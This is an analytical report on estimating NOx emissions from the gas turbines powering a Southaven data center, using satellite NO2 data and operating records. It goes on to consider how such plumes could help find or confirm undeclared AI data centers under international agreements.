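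The first plume at Southaven appeared in December 2025, with corrected emissions of 530 ± 220 kg an hour. Emissions were markedly higher from February and peaked at about 1,250 ± 235 kg an hour in August. They averaged 870 ± 165 kg an hour from March to mid-August. Without the calibration, that average would have been 489 kg an hour.

The quoted error of 165 kg an hour comes mostly from the spread between fortnights, which was 150 kg an hour. Some of that spread reflects real changes in emissions, because the fleet was growing. If it were all random error, the average of 11 fortnights would be more precise than the quoted error suggests. But the quoted error doesn't account for the possibility that a correction factor from remote plants is wrong for a city.

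In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines with SCR at the same site. Gauld and colleagues added up the turbines' hourly limits and got 47 kg an hour, a nineteenth of their estimate for the temporary fleet. They say their analysis could not have detected emissions that low. The ratio compares the temporary turbines, which had no such limits, with a plant that is still under construction, so it doesn't show that they broke a permit limit.

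### Emissions per kilowatt-hour

Gauld and colleagues' emission intensity of 0.93 ± 0.18 g/kWh is based on 933.5 MW, the average installed capacity of the turbines without SCR. The turbines generated much less than that on average.

To estimate power output, Qiang and colleagues used a table of running hours for June 2026 that the operator's consultant had given regulators. The turbines without SCR ran for 14,300 hours in total that month, about 44% of the hours available to the 45 units listed. Qiang and colleagues assumed that each turbine produced 80% of its rated power while running, and applied the June pattern to the other months. On these assumptions, the turbines without SCR generated an average of about 463 MW from April to July.

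If the turbines produced 463 MW and emitted 870 kg an hour, their emissions intensity was 1.9 g/kWh, twice the published figure. If they ran at full power whenever they were on, it was 1.5 g/kWh. Both intensities are approximate because the periods differ by a few weeks.

| Plant | NOx | Megawatts | g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines without SCR, Gauld and colleagues | 870 kg/h | 934 installed | 0.93 |
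| The same emissions, divided by estimated output | 870 kg/h | 463 generated | 1.9 |
| Temporary turbines without SCR, Qiang and colleagues' inventory | 211 kg/h | 463 generated | 0.46 |
| Permanent plant, permit limits | 47 kg/h | 1,240 rated | 0.038 |
| TVA Southaven, stack monitors | 21 kg/h | About 800 rated | 0.026 |

The TVA figure is also based on rated capacity. If the plant averaged half its rated output, its intensity would be about 0.05 g/kWh. Even at the lowest estimate in the table, the temporary turbines without SCR emit roughly ten times as much for their size as the TVA plant by either measure.

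### Does using the highest values inflate the estimate?

Gauld and colleagues average only the highest fifth of their flow estimates, because the flow of NO2 should peak partway along the plume. But noise alone would raise the average of the highest fifth above the overall average, by 1.4 times the noise's standard deviation if the noise follows a bell curve.

One of their checks suggests the effect is small here. They repeated the calculation with the highest 30% and the highest 10% of the values, and the results for Southaven differed by less than 1%. If the noise follows a bell curve, the two results should differ by about 0.6 standard deviations, so a difference below 1% of 489 kg an hour implies a standard deviation of at most about 8 kg an hour. Choosing the highest fifth would then add no more than about 12 kg an hour, or 20 after calibration.

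This check doesn't catch an error that raises the readings across the whole plume, such as leftover city pollution. It may also be of little use for the weakest plumes. The software reports an emission rate only if it finds a plume, so a weak source is more likely to be detected in a fortnight when random error makes it look stronger. The first detection, in December, could easily be too high for this reason. Qiang and colleagues' records suggest that the turbines never emitted more than about 120 kg an hour before April, less than a quarter of the 530 kg an hour that Gauld and colleagues found.

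This problem should not affect the later average much, because Gauld and colleagues used all 11 fortnights from March to mid-August and did not leave out those with faint plumes.

### Does a calibration from remote plants work in a city?

The seven calibration plants test most of the method, but not how Gauld and colleagues removed the background at Southaven. There they subtracted a map of NO2 from before the turbines arrived, instead of the average NO2 upwind, which they used at the remote plants. The factor of 1.78 and the scatter of 213 kg an hour, both measured at the remote plants, therefore don't account for errors in that map.

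The map covers December to June, while the study runs through the following August. Scaling the map corrects for changes in the level of city pollution in summer, but not for changes in its pattern. Winds also vary between fortnights. If they blow toward Memphis more often than in the months the map covers, some of the city's NO2 will remain in the plume. Qiang and colleagues' wind tests make it unlikely that this explains the increase, but it could still add to the emission estimate.

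The correction factor may be too large for a city. Part of the low bias at remote plants occurs because the model behind the satellite data has too little NO2 near the ground. Around Memphis, the model includes a lot of low-lying pollution, so its profile over the plume may be more accurate and the correction needed may be smaller. Nobody has tested this at a city plant with stack monitors and emissions as large as those at Southaven.

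Even so, the correction can't explain all of the disagreement with the operating records. The smallest factor at any of the seven plants, 1.44, would give about 700 kg an hour. With no correction, the estimate would still be more than twice Qiang and colleagues' 216 kg an hour.

### What the operating records imply

Qiang and colleagues calculated the fleet's emissions from each turbine's capacity, running hours, fuel use and expected NOx per unit of fuel. For most of the units without SCR, they took the expected NOx from manufacturers' specifications compiled by the operator's consultant, equivalent to about 25 ppm. For the remaining models, they used the EPA average for turbines with water injection.

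Estimated emissions averaged 216 kg an hour from April to July, or 162–269 kg if the turbines ran at 60–100% of their rated power. The turbines without SCR emitted 98% of the total. The consultant's fuel figures look low and may leave out the heat in the exhaust's water vapour, but correcting them raises the average only to about 230 kg an hour.

Two checks support this inventory. Stack tests of two turbines of a similar type in California measured 0.36 and 0.38 g/kWh, close to the inventory's 0.36 for the most common models at Southaven. Scheduled deliveries through the gas pipeline, combined with the same stack tests, imply 181–309 kg an hour from mid-July to September. This second check doesn't depend on the running hours the operator reported after June. But both checks assume that water injection worked as well at Southaven as in the tests.

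If the NOx controls didn't work at all, 463 MW of turbines would emit about 670 kg an hour, based on EPA's average of 1.45 g/kWh for uncontrolled turbines. If they ran at full power whenever they were on, they would emit about 840 kg an hour. To match Gauld and colleagues' estimate of 870 kg an hour, the whole fleet would have to run at full power with essentially no working controls. That's possible, but it seems more likely that the estimate is too high.

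But the satellite data also suggest that 216 is too low. To rule out the two TVA plants, Qiang and colleagues simulated how the plants' emissions would spread and what TEMPO would measure. They found that TVA Southaven would have had to emit 65 times as much as it did to produce the observed increase. Its monitors recorded an average of 20.5 kg an hour from April to June, so it would have had to emit about 1,300 kg an hour. Different assumptions about chemistry give roughly 1,100 to 1,800.

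The temporary turbines are 1.5 km from TVA Southaven, so they should need to emit a broadly similar amount. By this simulation, 216 kg an hour would produce about a sixth of the increase that TEMPO measured. Qiang and colleagues don't make this comparison. The simulation also has weaknesses. It used 101 scans from 42 days, while the measured increase came from 310 scans on 113 days. About three-quarters of that increase occurred in winds below 3 metres per second, when plumes are hard to simulate.

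| Estimate for Southaven | Period in 2026 | NOx |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory from operating records | April–July | 216 kg/h (162–269) |
| Gas deliveries and stack tests | Mid-July–September | 181–309 kg/h |
| NAACP court filing, 33 turbines | Annual potential | 260 kg/h |
| Gauld and colleagues, before calibration | March–mid-August | 489 kg/h |
| Gauld and colleagues, after calibration | March–mid-August | 870 ± 165 kg/h |
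| Implied by the simulation of TVA Southaven | April–July | About 1,300 kg/h |

The NAACP, a civil rights organization that is suing the company, estimated NOx emissions of 2,508 short tons a year for 33 turbines, according to Scientific American. The fleet already had more than 33 turbines when the NAACP made the filing.

The estimates based on fuel and equipment are all near or below 300 kg an hour, while those based on satellite columns are all near or above 500 kg an hour. My best estimate is several hundred kilograms an hour, between the two groups. That would mean the water injection works less well than specified and the satellite correction is somewhat too large. SpaceXAI does not publish hourly emissions, which could settle the question, and did not respond to Scientific American's requests for comment.

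In August and September, the increase in NO2 near the turbines was 2.4 times as large as in spring, although the capacity without SCR had grown by only 20%. Lighter winds explain about a third of the difference. The turbines may have run harder, but the gas deliveries are consistent with only a modest rise in emissions if each unit of fuel produced the same amount of NOx as before.

### How small a fleet would have shown?

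Qiang and colleagues calculate that their method would have detected the Southaven plant in spring if it had emitted about 100 kg an hour, or 150 kg an hour for an 80% chance of detection. They reach these figures by assuming that the inventory's 216 kg an hour caused the increase, then working out how much smaller the source could have been and still been detected. If the turbines emitted 870 kg an hour, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 410 kg an hour.

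The threshold in megawatts doesn't have this problem. Whatever the turbines emitted, the method needed about 47% of it to detect them, which corresponds to about 220 MW of average output from turbines without SCR. At the rate these turbines ran, producing that much would take nearly 600 MW of installed capacity. An 80% chance of detection would require about 320 MW of output, or about 870 MW of installed capacity.

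The timing of the detection fits these figures. Through March 2026, the fleet had less than 700 MW of capacity, including the turbines with SCR, and the increase in NO2 stayed small. Qiang and colleagues added up the data month by month from February, and the increase became statistically significant in May, when the fleet reached 1,500 MW.

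## What does a plume reveal about the computing behind it?

A plume shows that something at or near a site is burning fuel, but not whether that fuel is powering computers. Repeated measurements show roughly how much the burning changes over time. Even at a known computing campus, an estimate of power output from the NOx emission rate alone is uncertain by a factor of about thirty, and an estimate of the amount of computing is more uncertain than that.

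### Finding, confirming and following

An analyst might use NO2 data to find an unknown plant, to confirm that a suspected plant is running, or to follow a known plant over time. Each use requires the plant to emit a different amount of NOx. We can illustrate this with the random error of 43 kg an hour estimated earlier for a year of TEMPO data.

A search needs a high detection threshold because it covers so many places. In late summer, Qiang and colleagues searched 227,072 map cells in the contiguous United States. If errors follow a bell curve, the threshold for that many cells must be about 4.5 times the random error to expect fewer than one false alarm. At a single suspected site, a signal of twice the error is useful evidence, because chance alone would produce one only about once in 44 tries. Following a plant over time means comparing two uncertain measurements, so a modest change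 stands out only if the plant emits much more than it would need to for detection.

| Use | Signal needed | NOx | Output at 0.42 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an unknown plant | 4.5 times the error | 190 kg/h | 460 MW |
| Confirm a suspected plant | Twice the error | 90 kg/h | 200 MW |
| Notice a 25% change from one year to the next | 11 times the error | 490 kg/h | 1,160 MW |

These are best cases because they leave out the uneven background. Most of the strong sources a search finds will also be real but won't be power plants for data centers, and a higher threshold can't solve that problem.

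### Finding an unknown plant

Beirle and colleagues' catalogue gives an idea of how many other sources a search would find. Of its 1,139 sources, 643 were within 15 km of a fuel-burning power plant above 100 MW. Another 194 were within 15 km of a city of more than 100,000 people but not of such a plant, and the remaining 302 were near neither.

Beirle and colleagues don't say how many of the matched plants burn gas. Gas is the main fuel of 2,291 of the 4,741 plants in the database they used, but its share among the detected sources is probably much smaller, because coal plants usually emit more. The ten strongest sources are all related to coal.

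The paper lists the ten strongest sources and every hundredth one after that. Five of these 21 had no match, so Beirle and colleagues looked into them individually.

| Rank in catalogue | NOx | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,900 kg/h | Coal liquefaction plant, South Africa |
| 300 | 1,150 kg/h | Mining facilities, Peru |
| 600 | 680 kg/h | Cement plant, Saudi Arabia |
| 700 | 610 kg/h | Mining and industrial area, China |
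| 1,100 | 250 kg/h | Cement plant, Tunisia |

The Tunisian cement plant emits about as much as the whole turbine fleet at Southaven, judging by the turbines' operating records. An NO2 map does not show whether a plume comes from a cement plant or from turbines.

Five examples are too few to describe all 302 unmatched sources. But the catalogue's data end in November 2021, when data centers still bought nearly all their electricity from the grid, so almost none of the 302 can be power plants serving data centers. Most must be cement works, metal smelters, mines and other industrial sites.

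An analyst who made a new catalogue in the same way could expect roughly 300 unexplained sources worldwide. Comparing the new catalogue with the old one would remove most of them. If 15% were new after five years, which is a guess, about 45 would be left to check by other means.

But a captive plant may not be among the unexplained sources. The Southaven turbines are 1.5 km from a large TVA gas plant, so this matching rule would have attributed their NOx to a known power plant. Checking every new source, matched or not, would raise the number to check from 45 to about 170. Without the catalogue's six-month minimum, the number would be higher still. Beirle and colleagues had 2,475 candidates before they applied that minimum and their other final tests.

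A source can also be matched to the wrong facility. The catalogue links one German source to the Ensdorf power plant, but the official emissions register lists an ironworks and a coking plant there. Good registers make such errors easy to catch. Every German source in the catalogue matched a facility in the register, so a new source without a match would quickly attract attention.

Checking a few hundred sites is manageable, since detailed images usually show whether a site is a mine or a cement works. The greater weakness is that the search would miss many captive plants. The average planned plant in *The Power Behind AI* would emit 62 kg an hour, which is below the search's detection threshold even in the best case.

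### Confirming a suspected plant

An analyst who knows a plant's location can use wind rotation and a map from before the plant existed. If the start date is also known, the analyst can test whether NO2 rose after that date and not before, as it did at Southaven. Other records can support the timing. Qiang and colleagues found that the site's contracted pipeline capacity increased on May 7, 2026, the month in which the fleet reached 1.5 GW.

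A simple example shows how informative a detection is. Suppose permits and photographs show that a campus has gas turbines but not whether they are running, and an analyst puts the chance that they are at 50%. If the turbines are running without selective catalytic reduction (SCR), satellites have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in NO2 over four months. If they are idle, noise or another source still has a 5% chance of producing an apparent increase. These numbers are illustrative, although Qiang and colleagues' method would achieve the 80% at Southaven for about 320 MW of output.

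Among 200 such campuses, half with running turbines, the satellites would detect an increase at 80 of the 100 running plants and 5 of the 100 idle ones. A detection would therefore raise the chance that a campus's turbines are running from 50% to 94% (80 out of 85), and a non-detection would lower it to 17% (20 out of 115).

The result is very different for plants with SCR. The table assumes that satellites would detect an increase at only 7% of these plants when they are running, barely more than at idle ones. The middle row assumes that the plant has a 50% chance of having SCR.

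| Turbines | Chance of detection if running | Chance they are running, after a detection | Chance they are running, after no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without SCR | 80% | 94% | 17% |
| Controls unknown | 44% | 90% | 37% |
| With SCR | 7% | 58% | 49% |

A non-detection at a plant with SCR provides almost no information. When a plant's controls are unknown, but its turbines are running and satellites have detected an increase in nitrogen dioxide, there is a 92% chance that the turbines have no SCR.

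The 5% false alarm rate matters as much as the 80% detection rate. If a neighboring plant might have raised its output, the false alarm rate could be 20%, and a detection at a plant without SCR would then raise the chance only to 80%. Qiang and colleagues checked 15 other cities in the same TEMPO scans and found no significant increase from April to July in any of them. That is encouraging, but zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. They also compared Southaven with 80 other locations, and it ranked first by all four statistical methods. However, they chose locations with no documented changes at power plants within 20 km, so this comparison provides little evidence about false alarms caused by neighbors.

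The example also shows why the same plume is much weaker evidence in a search. At a campus with turbines, a plume indicates that the plant is running, because an idle plant emits nothing. An unexplained source on a world map could instead be a cement works, which would produce a plume just as reliably. If 1% of such sources were captive plants, the chance that a given source was one would still be 1% after its plume was detected.

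### Following a known plant

Large changes are the easiest to detect. The Navajo coal plant in Arizona closed at the end of 2019, and Beirle and colleagues' estimates for 2020 and 2021 are close to zero. Smaller changes take longer to detect. The fortnightly estimates for Southaven from March to mid-August 2026 had a spread of 150 kg an hour. If that spread were all random error, two fortnights would have to differ by about 420 kg an hour, nearly half the average, for the change to be clear.

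Tracking a plant's emissions over time can show how much its turbines are used, which counting them can't. Gauld and colleagues found that emissions at Southaven lagged behind installed capacity, and concluded that the operator was running only some of the turbines.

NOx emissions can fall without a fall in power output. At Southaven, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines with SCR generated 22% of the fleet's electricity and emitted 2% of its NOx. If the permanent plant, with SCR on every turbine, replaced the temporary fleet, emissions could drop from several hundred kilograms an hour to less than 50. The drop would look much like a shutdown in the satellite data, even if the data center ran as before.

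### From NOx to computing power

Working backwards from a plume to computing takes three steps:

output (MW) = emission rate (kg/h) ÷ emission intensity (g/kWh)

power for computing (MW) = output × share that reaches the computing equipment

computing capacity = power for computing × capacity per megawatt

Researchers often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the data center directory of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Omaha campus has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028, or 2,290 per megawatt. Power would rise by two-thirds, while computing capacity would grow 4.5-fold because newer chips do more computing per watt.

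The table shows the three steps for a plant that emits 200 kg an hour, assuming 80% of the electricity reaches the computing equipment and the rest goes to cooling and other losses.

| Emission intensity | Output | H100-equivalents, at 840 per MW | H100-equivalents, at 2,290 per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 g/kWh (Southaven, Gauld and colleagues) | 215 MW | 144,000 | 394,000 |
| 0.42 g/kWh (ordinary low-NOx burner) | 476 MW | 320,000 | 872,000 |
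| 0.033 g/kWh (SCR at 2 ppm) | 6,060 MW | 4.1 million | 11.1 million |

The estimate of computing varies by a factor of 28 depending on the emission intensity alone, and the choice of chips widens the range to a factor of 77. A better satellite would therefore hardly help, even if it cut the error in the emission rate from 40% to 10%.

Evidence beyond the plume rules out the top of the range, but the remaining range is still wide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a single campus with 11 million H100-equivalents isn't plausible.

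Knowing the equipment narrows the range further. For water-injected turbines, like most of those at Southaven, the intensity should fall within a factor of four, between about 0.36 g/kWh if the injection works as specified and 1.45 g/kWh if it doesn't work at all.

At Southaven, someone who had only the plume and the turbine specifications would have estimated about twice as much computing as the site could hold. Dividing Gauld and colleagues' emission estimate of 870 kg an hour by the 0.46 g/kWh in Qiang and colleagues' inventory gives an output of 1,900 MW. But the turbines without SCR had an average installed capacity of only 934 MW over that period, and Gauld and colleagues put the data center's total computing demand in July at nearly 1,000 MW, for roughly 770,000 chips.

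The method also assumes that all the computing runs on the plant's electricity. A campus that draws part of its power from the grid will have more computing than its plume implies, as is probably the case at Abilene.

### Why steady emissions don't identify a data center

Steady emissions alone don't identify a data center. Data centers use nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, but so do many other users. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. They cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency sites with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, some of them as large as 500 MW. They conclude that the size of a steady load can't show that a site is used for AI.

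NO2 is a weaker test of whether a plant's output is steady than an electricity meter, because satellites measure it only in daylight. Even in daylight, the estimates scatter enough to hide ordinary variations in output.

NO2 measurements also cannot show what the computers are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that the chips in a training run alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, and that power use rises and falls with each cycle. This pattern can help distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model. But a two-week average of NO2 images blends more than a million cycles, and even a single image blends many, because the plume contains NOx emitted over the previous few hours.

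### NO2 in proposals for verifying AI agreements

Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of advanced AI, along with ways to check that countries comply. Checking compliance includes finding data centers that a country hasn't declared. NO2 barely features in this literature.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and sorted their methods into categories. Six proposals include satellite surveillance, five include aerial surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption. Koopmanschap and Barten have no category for exhaust gases and never mention NO2. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) comes closest, suggesting that surveillance of power grids and off-grid generation could reveal large AI data centers, but that suggestion doesn't mention emissions either. *Could Underwater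 Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers heat, sound and visual surveillance.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that ordinary satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment, though they note that this figure rests on a single analysis. NO2 measurements, by contrast, typically reveal a gas plant only if it is at least a few hundred megawatts and lacks SCR. They reveal nothing about a data center that runs on grid power.

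NO2 measurements could still fill a gap in monitoring power consumption, which depends on utility records. Those records don't include electricity that a campus generates for itself. Satellites can detect NO2 from these campuses without a utility's cooperation, provided they emit enough.

Any such detection would need a follow-up on the ground. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes satellite images as most useful in combination with inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility of inspecting every aluminum smelter to make sure that nobody has turned one into a secret data center. The unexplained sources in an NO2 catalogue would also need inspection. Scher and Thiergart are skeptical of searching for data centers by any method, and recommend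 tracking the chips instead.

Existing studies that track data centers from space rely on photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a 100 MW project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Colossus 1 in Memphis. In Ajman, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations. In Memphis, the study identified gas turbines by their round exhaust stacks and air filters, and counted 12 in an image from October 2025.

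The study found such images good for tracking construction, but poor for finding data centers from scratch or showing whether a finished one is operating. It recommends research on thermal, radar, multispectral and hyperspectral imagery, but misses an opportunity by not mentioning NO2. Detecting a plume can show that a site's turbines are running, which would add to what a photograph can show about how many there are and sometimes which model.

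Photographs, though, are better than plumes for estimating a campus's size. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI counts cooling units and fans to work out how much power a data center can use. The Federation of American Scientists reports that this method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus 1, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The top of that range is 2.5 times the bottom, whereas the range from a plume is a factor of 28 when the equipment is unknown.
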